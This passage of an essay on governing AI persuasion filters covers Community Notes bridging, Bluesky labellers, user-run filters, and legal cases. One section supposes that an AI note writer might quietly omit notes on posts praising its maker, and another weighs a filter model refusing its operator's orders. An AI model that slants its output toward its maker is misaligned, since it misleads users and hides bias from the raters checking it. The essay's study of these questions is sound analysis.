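| Only one camp rates it | 100 of 100 | None | 100% | 0.42 | 0.08 |

The first two notes would do equally well under majority rule. But viewpoint alone explains every rating of the second note: 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1 for the camp that likes it, and 0.5 + 0 − 0.5 = 0 for the other. Its intercept is therefore zero, and another thousand supporters from the first camp would not raise it. For the third note, the intercept and the viewpoint factor must add up to 0.5, but the ratings don't determine how to divide it between them, so the split depends on the penalty. The table assumes a penalty five times as heavy on the intercept as on the factor, so a camp that votes alone gains very little.

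An operator could use the same method to approve changes to a filter's definition of manipulation, or to decide whether to label a leaflet it had quarantined for thousands of people. It would then need support from both camps before acting against one of them, but it would still choose the cut-off and the number of viewpoint dimensions. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X uses a single viewpoint scale. A tram might divide a city by district rather than party. If the scale reflected national politics, a note that both parties liked in one district could look like a consensus even if the rest of the city hated it.

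Bridging can also keep useful notes from appearing, since a true note will fail if one camp dislikes it. *Community Notes* (2025) adds that bridging doesn't address bias due to omission, that relatively few notes get published, and that the voting takes time. The 2026 figures from Miller and colleagues at SpaceXAI support the last two points. Among human-written notes with enough ratings, only 10.4% on average reached the status needed to be shown to all users. X gives AI note writers a list of the posts with the clearest user demand for a note, and the median post was about ten hours old when it joined the list. On the broadest list, which requires much weaker signs of demand, the median age was about three hours. A persuasion filter has to act on most messages within seconds, so bridging could govern its rules and mass mailings but not each private message.

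Accuracy looks better. A 2024 study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines, cited by Miller and colleagues, found 97% of the notes it examined entirely accurate. That result predates AI-written notes, which X has allowed since September 2025. The number of notes shown each day has since risen by 86%. The largest AI writer, which SpaceXAI runs itself, wrote 52% of the notes shown in June 2026. When it and another writer both proposed notes on a post, its note came first 60% of the time. Miller and colleagues measure success mainly by whether raters found the notes helpful, so their paper doesn't establish that AI-written notes are as accurate as earlier ones.

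People still decide which notes appear, but they can rate only the notes that have been proposed. On 42% of the posts with a published note, every proposed note came from AI. SpaceXAI's AI note writer selects which posts to write notes for, discards many drafts, and deletes some notes after as few as three ratings. It runs on Grok models, which Finke and Casper found to be the most favourable to their own maker. If it proposed fewer notes on posts that praised the company, raters would not see the missing notes. Nobody has shown that it does this, and X gives outsiders several ways to check. The writer's code, its prompts and the ratings are public, and anyone who qualifies can write a competing note.

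### Could the filter refuse an order?

The companies that build leading models have published rules that might lead a filter to refuse an illegitimate order. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the *California Law Review*, reports that Anthropic's constitution for Claude says the model should refuse to "help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) said the company would not allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion", for manipulation, or for undermining human autonomy. The October 2026 version, announced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, has human agency as one of its five underlying values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.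 Mowshowitz considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

A filter built on such a model might well refuse an order to block every post that criticises a minister, but a subtler order would be harder to recognise. A model that only scores messages does not need the threshold, so the operator can lower it from 0.8 to 0.7 without involving the model. The change from "money" to "money or support" would look like routine policy. The constitution may also not cover the filter, since Mor, Abend and colleagues write in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that it applies to Claude's mainline, general-purpose models. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) warns that the model's behaviour might not always match the document.

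There is also a good argument against relying heavily on refusal. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that if the company trained models to obey or refuse instructions based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be making moral judgments at a very broad level. A filter that rejected its operator's orders on those grounds would shift power from the operator to the model's maker. OpenAI instead makes the narrower promise that it will never use its hidden instructions to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. That promise would not bind another company that built a filter on an OpenAI model.

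Even a model that recognised an illegitimate order could not stop a determined operator, who could retrain or replace it. The published rules tell models not to resist this. The Decoder's *Anthropic rewrites Claude's rulebook to explain why values matter* reports that Claude's constitution ranks safety above ethics. According to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Releases Updated Claude Constitution* (2026), the constitution says that Claude should not override people's ability to correct and control it. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026) reports that OpenAI's revised Model Spec adds a principle of cooperating with people who monitor, correct or stop a model. These rules are sensible, because a model with bad judgement that resisted correction would be far more dangerous than one that an operator could misuse, but they limit the model to declining to help.

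A model's refusal can still delay an operator and make a policy change harder to keep secret. The operator has to have the model retrained or find a more compliant one, and each person involved might tell a journalist. The public log should therefore record refusals of policy changes as well as every replacement of the model. Who can rewrite the model's rules also matters. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, observes that Anthropic's document doesn't specify who is in charge of changing it or who has to approve a change.

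### Does openness help manipulators?

The most serious objection to these safeguards is that manipulators could use them to learn how to avoid the filter. A fraudster who could read its definitions, threshold and change log would know which phrases to drop and when an old trick had started working again. Detailed explanations of each block would help the fraudster even more. Operators have used this argument for years to justify keeping the workings of spam filters secret, and it is a good argument in the case of fraud.

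The case for keeping a filter's rules secret is weaker for political messages. If a campaign reads a rule against invented quotations and stops inventing them, the rule has worked. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* recommends that an AI system use a decision method that works even if users largely know what it is. That passage concerns people who might falsely tell a chatbot that they are nurses, but the advice applies to filters too. Once published, a rule that checks whether a sender has proved its identity holds up much better than one that looks for certain words. Secrecy also does little against attackers who test drafts on their own accounts.

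An operator could publish its rules on political and other contested speech in full and keep the technical signs of fraud confidential. It could then cheat by classifying an inconvenient message as fraud, so anyone whose message the filter blocks under the secret rules should be able to have an independent reviewer examine both the message and the rule.

Delayed publication would protect some details while they are most useful to attackers. Community Notes already releases data on the status of notes 48 hours late. A filter's operator could publish a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each new set of instructions on the day it took effect, and the full text a month later. Anyone could then check that the text matched the fingerprint, so the operator couldn't secretly rewrite it. During an election campaign, the delay would have to be short enough for people to read the changes before they voted.

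Confidential auditors could examine whatever remains secret. Ben Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic's no-veto testers signal a shift in AI oversight* that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, the same access as employees and kept no power to veto what they published. Auditors with similar access to a filter could read the fraud rules, check how often the operator used them against political messages, and publish the totals without revealing the rules. However, auditors picked by the operator would have a reason to stay on good terms with it, and those picked by a government might favour the party in power. Letting rival parties each nominate an auditor who has the right to publish separately would reduce both risks.

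## Competing filters and filters that users run themselves

Audits, logs and appeals leave the same operator in charge of the filter. Another way to limit the operator's power is to let people who distrust it choose a different filter or run their own. An operator that could lose its users has a reason to treat them fairly, provided they can tell when it doesn't and have a better alternative.

### The middleware proposal

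In 2020 a Stanford working group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed that competing middleware companies make decisions about content instead of the big platforms. Each company would tailor search results and social media feeds for the users who chose it. Fukuyama argued that large companies had neither the capacity nor the legitimacy to decide what information to amplify or suppress, according to Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal*.

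Hogg, DiResta and colleagues developed the idea with Fukuyama's help in *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware* (2024). They wanted users to be able to combine services from several providers, such as a fact-checker for posts and a filter that moves sustainable domestic goods up Amazon's search results. They conceded that this depends on platforms letting such services in. Most big platforms hadn't embraced the idea, and X had backtracked.

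*Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes an audited marketplace of open-source ranking algorithms that users could install, adjust, or copy and modify. Users could also see the feed a different algorithm would have given them. For a persuasion filter, that comparison may be more useful than the marketplace. People rarely look for material they have never seen, but a voter might well switch after learning that a rival filter would have delivered 12 leaflets that theirs blocked.

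### Choice on Bluesky

The largest working example is Bluesky, a social network that grew by nearly 60% in 2025 to 41 million users, according to Bluesky (2026). Anyone has been able to publish a custom feed there since 2023 and run a labelling service since March 2024. A labeller reads the public stream of posts and attaches labels to some of them. Each subscriber's app then hides the labelled posts, warns about them or shows them as usual, depending on the subscriber's settings.

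In April 2024, soon after they started, independent labellers issued about 1.08 million labels on Bluesky, or 88.7% of the total, according to *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024). Only 36 of them had issued any labels, and one of the busiest served Japanese players of the game *Final Fantasy XIV*. But these counts don't measure how many people use the labels. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) points out that Bluesky's own moderation service, which applied 18.3 million labels in 2025, covers every account by default, while people have to find and subscribe to the others.

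Singh and colleagues also checked the default service's accuracy. They agreed with 83.7% of the labels in a sample of 1,000 labelled posts, but in 1,000 random posts the service had caught only 22% of those they considered harmful. A better competing service could therefore help users who found it by catching many of the harmful posts that the default misses.

Users also can't opt out of a base layer of filtering. Independent labels sit on top of Bluesky's own, and Bluesky runs extra labellers for Germany, India, Turkey, Russia and Brazil to comply with national law. Users who connect from those countries can't change the settings for these labellers. So far the German labeller has issued 68 labels, the Turkish one 31 and the Brazilian one 16. These numbers are tiny, but a government that wanted to hide something would only need to influence this layer, however many independent filters people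 had above it.

Custom feeds offer far more variety, but most have almost no audience. Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, collected data on 88,302 Bluesky feeds and interviewed 24 people who create them and two developers of feed-building tools. They counted people who had liked a feed as its subscribers, so the counts leave out anyone who reads a feed without liking it. By that measure, 44% of feeds had no subscribers. Among the rest, the median was three, and only 121 feeds had more than 1,000. The most popular had 50,757, or about 0.1% of Bluesky's users.

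### Filters that rewrite or reorder

Labels can only hide a post or put a warning on it. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?*, tested a browser extension called DIY-MOD that alters the upsetting part of a post and keeps the rest. They first interviewed 12 people who found ordinary posts distressing, including a veteran with post-traumatic stress disorder and someone with a severe phobia of centipedes. On Reddit, the extension they then built works like this:

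1. The user tells a chatbot what they want to avoid, and it asks questions until it has a usable filter.
2. OpenAI's GPT-4o compares each new post with the filter. If the post matches, GPT-4o picks about three promising changes, such as blurring a phrase, rewriting a sentence or turning part of a photo into a painting.
3. The system makes these changes, using Google's Gemini for the harder image edits.
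4. GPT-4o scores the results, and the extension shows the best one with a badge. The user can click to see the original.

Fifteen people, three of whom had taken part in the interviews, used the extension on their own Reddit feeds for about an hour while describing their reactions. They said they felt more in control and that the badges were essential to trusting the extension. Twelve of them later compared pairs of altered posts and preferred the system's first choice to one of its next four 63% of the time for images and 79% for text. The groups were small and had strong reasons to want a filter, and some people didn't come across a matching post during their hour.

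One participant preferred a vaccine infographic with the needle removed, because the facts were still there. Political argument is harder to edit safely. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh suggest that a similar tool could soften hostile political posts, but ask when that becomes misrepresentation. If a filter rewrote an angry message about the tram in a calm tone, the reader could no longer tell how strongly the sender felt. The badge and the link to the original limit the damage, as does the user having written the filter.

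Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let people reorder their feeds on X using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic human values, such as caring, tradition and achievement. GPT-4o scores each post from 0 to 6 for how strongly it expresses each value, and the user gives each value a weight from −1 to 1. The system multiplies each score by its weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals first. If a user sets caring to 1, dominance to −1 and every other value to 0, a post that scores 5 for caring and 2 for dominance gets a total of 3. It appears below a post that scores 4 for caring and 0 for dominance, which gets a total of 4.

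The researchers ran two experiments with participants' own X feeds. In March 2025, they showed 141 people two unlabelled versions of their feed side by side, one of them reordered, and asked which had more posts expressing a value they held strongly. Each person did this four times. Participants picked the reordered feed 76.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In July 2025, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders and then tried to pick out the feed that followed their settings. They succeeded 63.4% of the time overall, 72.6% when they had moved one slider and 61.5% when they had moved more.

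If people who couldn't tell the feeds apart guessed at random, the overall figure of roughly 63.4% means participants recognised their own settings in only about 27% of trials and guessed correctly in half of the other 73%. Users would therefore often fail to notice if an operator ignored their sliders. Giving people controls doesn't remove the need for audits to check that the controls work.

### Running the filter yourself

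When a filter runs on the user's own device, as Google's Scam Detection does, the company still controls the model. A user could take over that control by downloading an open-weight model, which its developer has published for anyone to run. The user would keep a copy, write the rules and decide whether to accept updates, so nobody else could lower the threshold for flagging content a week before a vote.

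The best open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones, which probably matters little against ordinary scams. It would matter more against the newest persuasive AIs, because Christiano's argument assumes that the defender's AI is as good as the attacker's.

A phone would also have to run a much smaller model than the best open-weight ones. Filtering can take a lot of computation. DIY-MOD, for example, may make 50 to 250 calls to large commercial models for each batch of about 25 posts. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh hope to move only part of the analysis onto the user's device.

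A user who refuses all updates would also lose protection against new fraud, because most unsafe sites disappear within minutes. A sensible design would have the device fetch a live list of fraudulent sites from an outside service and use a local model, which changes only with the user's consent, to judge everything else.

People who need a bigger model could use a sealed cloud, as Gwern proposes for guardian angels. The filter runs on a company's servers, inside hardware that encrypts memory so that the company's staff can't read it. Before sending anything, the user's device gets a signed fingerprint of the loaded software from the hardware and compares it with the fingerprint of a version that outsiders have inspected. If the two differ, the device sends nothing. This prevents the company from secretly swapping in different software, but a biased model would still pass if it was the one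 the company had published. The user also has to trust the hardware maker.

### Getting permission from the platform

A filter that runs on top of a platform needs the platform's cooperation or the legal right to operate without it. In 2021 Facebook sent a threatening letter to Louis Barclay, a developer in Britain, over a browser tool called Unfollow Everything. Barclay took the tool down rather than risk a lawsuit, according to the Knight Institute's *Federal Judge Says Challenge in Zuckerman v. Meta Cannot Go Forward Yet*.

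Ethan Zuckerman, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, wanted to release a similar tool called Unfollow Everything 2.0. It would effectively turn off a user's Facebook newsfeed by unfollowing all their friends, groups and pages. The Knight First Amendment Institute sued Meta on Zuckerman's behalf in May 2024, before he had released the tool. According to the Knight Institute's *Zuckerman v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, he asked the court to declare that Section 230 protected the tool or, failing that, that the tool would not break Meta's terms of service or the federal and Californian laws against computer intrusion. The case relied on the clause of Section 230 that had protected Kaspersky when it blocked Zango's software, but applied it to a user's tool that would filter the platform itself.

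Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley dismissed the case on 22 November 2024 without deciding whether the clause applied. Zuckerman hadn't built the tool, so the judge would have had to guess how it worked and which of Meta's terms it might break, as Bloomberg Law's *Meta Beats Immunity Suit From Maker of Facebook ‘Unfollow’ Tool* (2024) reported. She left Zuckerman free to sue again, but the Knight Institute now lists the case as concluded.

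Courts have good reason not to rule on software that doesn't exist yet, but this means developers have to build a tool before they can find out whether a platform may legally stop it. Zuckerman expected the coding to take about six weeks. A persuasion filter would cost far more to build, and an investor might not want to fund one without knowing whether a platform could block it.

A later case gives developers more hope. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, with an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant out of its shop, and Perplexity declined to make the assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against computer intrusion, and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026.

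On 4 August the Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the injunction. It reasoned that the person using the assistant, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The maker of a filter that runs in a user's browser could use the same argument. EFF, which supported Perplexity in court, says that this law often worries developers who create new ways to use websites.

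However, the court limited its ruling to the facts of the case. It left open other legal claims against Perplexity and said Amazon could still control access through its terms of service. A platform might therefore be unable to sue a filter's maker under this law but still be able to close the accounts of people who use the filter.

Even with permission, a filter can sort only what it receives. The browser extension that reordered X feeds worked on posts that X's algorithm had already selected. If a platform's own filter removed a leaflet, no later filter could restore it. Competition therefore has to include the filters that remove content, or those filters have to stay very narrow.

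### Moving, comparing and paying

Someone who has spent a year correcting a filter will hesitate to start again with another. DIY-MOD lets users export their filters as a file and import them elsewhere, and one participant was excited about giving hers to a parent with the same phobia. An instruction in ordinary language, such as "hide fake deadlines", should be fairly easy to move between filters, but a record of everything the user has clicked on is harder to move, particularly if the platform keeps it. Zhou and colleagues found that independent feed creators lack the detailed data Bluesky holds on how people interact with posts, which puts them at a disadvantage against Bluesky's own feeds.

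Switching filters also has to take little thought, because so few people change a default. A phone could run a rival filter alongside the usual one for a day each month and list the messages on which they disagreed. People would then see the differences without looking for them, and might come to think more highly of the rival, as Google users did of Bing after trying it.

Funding independent filters remains a problem. The feed creators Zhou and colleagues interviewed are mostly unpaid hobbyists, and they disagree about whether to earn more than their costs. Bluesky's *Labeling Services Microgrants* describes a $10,000 fund for independent labellers, now closed to applications.

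Cost also favours large filters. Suppose a filter checks 20,000 posts a day at one cent each, or about $6,000 a month. Each subscriber would have to pay $6 a month if there were 1,000 of them, but only six cents if there were 100,000. A small filter could make up the difference with advertising, but Adblock Plus shows how an operator can end up serving the advertisers. Cheaper models would help more, because modest subscriptions could then cover a small filter's costs.

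### Ten filters that share one model

Competing filters may be less different than they look. DIY-MOD and the value-ranked feeds do different things, but both rely on GPT-4o to judge posts. On Bluesky, one tool, SkyFeed, hosted 85% of custom feeds in 2024, according to earlier research cited by Zhou and colleagues. Rival browsers already use the same Google list of unsafe sites.

Suppose ten filters each serve a tenth of a city, and a residents' group sends everyone an honest leaflet about the tram. Each filter has a 5% chance of wrongly blocking it. If the filters use ten independent models, one filter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If they all use one model with the same rules and threshold, they all block the leaflet or all deliver it. The table also covers a case with three independent models, one used by four filters and the other two by three each.

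| Models behind the ten filters | Average share of readers who miss the leaflet | Chance that some readers miss it | Chance that more than half miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | 5% | 40% | About 1 in 360,000 |
| Three | 5% | 14% | About 1 in 140 |
| One | 5% | 5% | 1 in 20 |

The average loss is the same in every row. With ten models, mistakes happen more often but usually affect only a tenth of the city, and people using the other filters can tell their neighbours about the leaflet. A mistake is also easier to spot when nine filters deliver a message and one blocks it. When all ten filters use the same model, they all agree, and their agreement could look like confirmation that the leaflet was manipulative.

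Real filters would fall somewhere between these extremes. Developers train their models on much of the same text, so even separate models will share some mistakes. Filters that use the same model can still differ in their instructions and thresholds. Fasching and Lelkes found that seven moderation systems scored the same hateful sentences very differently, which suggests that using different models produces some variety.

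Sharing an AI model also makes capture easier. Besley and Prat's model implies that a government would have to win over ten independent operators one by one, but if they all rent the same AI model, it could put pressure on that model's maker alone. Operators should therefore have to publish which models and lists they use, and regulators should add up the market shares of filters that depend on the same model or list. Open-weight models also help, because a developer can't alter the copies that operators have already downloaded. But if nearly everyone downloads the same model, any bias it had at release will spread with it.

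### Flattering filters, shared facts and small operators

People may choose filters that tell them what they want to hear. Some DIY-MOD users worried about building their own "echo chamber", and one thought it unhealthy to have complete control. In the second experiment on value-ranked feeds, 47 people could adjust all 19 sliders, and 93.6% chose settings that at least loosely matched their own values. Posts about other people's welfare gained more prominence in their feeds than posts about personal success, so the feeds were not simply self-indulgent. The experiment didn't test whether these feeds made anyone better informed or more extreme.

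Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far people can mute a value, for example by keeping each user within some range of what the whole population sees. That might prevent the worst bubbles, but whoever set the range would have some of the power that user choice was supposed to take away.

A flattering filter gives its operator less power than a secretly slanted one. It matters whether the person asked for the slant, as with Miller's politician and intern. A voter who knowingly installs a filter that hides the tram's opponents may end up badly informed, but nobody has tricked them. The danger returns if the operator uses one political camp's trust to hide things its members would have wanted to see.

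Hogg and colleagues list echo chambers among the risks of middleware, along with polarisation and fragmented norms. If neighbours use filters with different standards, they may struggle to agree on basic facts about the tram, such as its cost. A common filter would give them more facts in common, but would also spread its mistakes to everyone. As a compromise, nearly everyone could share a filter against fraud, where people mostly agree, and choose their own filters for political argument. Adding notes that both camps support, like those on X, could give people some common facts without hiding anything. The shared filter would need a strict limit on what counts as fraud, since Russia's register shows how such a filter can grow to cover more.

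The most practical worry is that small operators are easier to hack or buy. In 2020 the developer of Nano Adblocker, a Chrome extension, sold it to buyers who released an update that collected users' data. Zhou and colleagues interviewed a developer who works alone on software that hosts a sizeable share of Bluesky's custom feeds. Somebody who took over that developer's account could alter thousands of feeds.

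Suppose a large operator has a 2% chance of being hacked or captured in a year, and each of ten small operators has a 10% chance. If the large operator's filter covers a whole city, an average of 2% of readers end up behind a compromised filter. If the small operators divide the city equally, the average rises to 10%. But the chance that more than half the city is affected falls from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 6,800, provided that one operator being compromised doesn't make it more likely that another will be.

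Ten small filters are therefore a poor choice for anyone concerned mainly about stolen messages, but a good one for anyone worried about someone swinging an election. Filters that run on the user's device can reduce the risk of theft, because the operator then has no store of messages for hackers to steal. But the device must refuse any update that would send messages out, and most users would have to rely on someone else to check updates for this.
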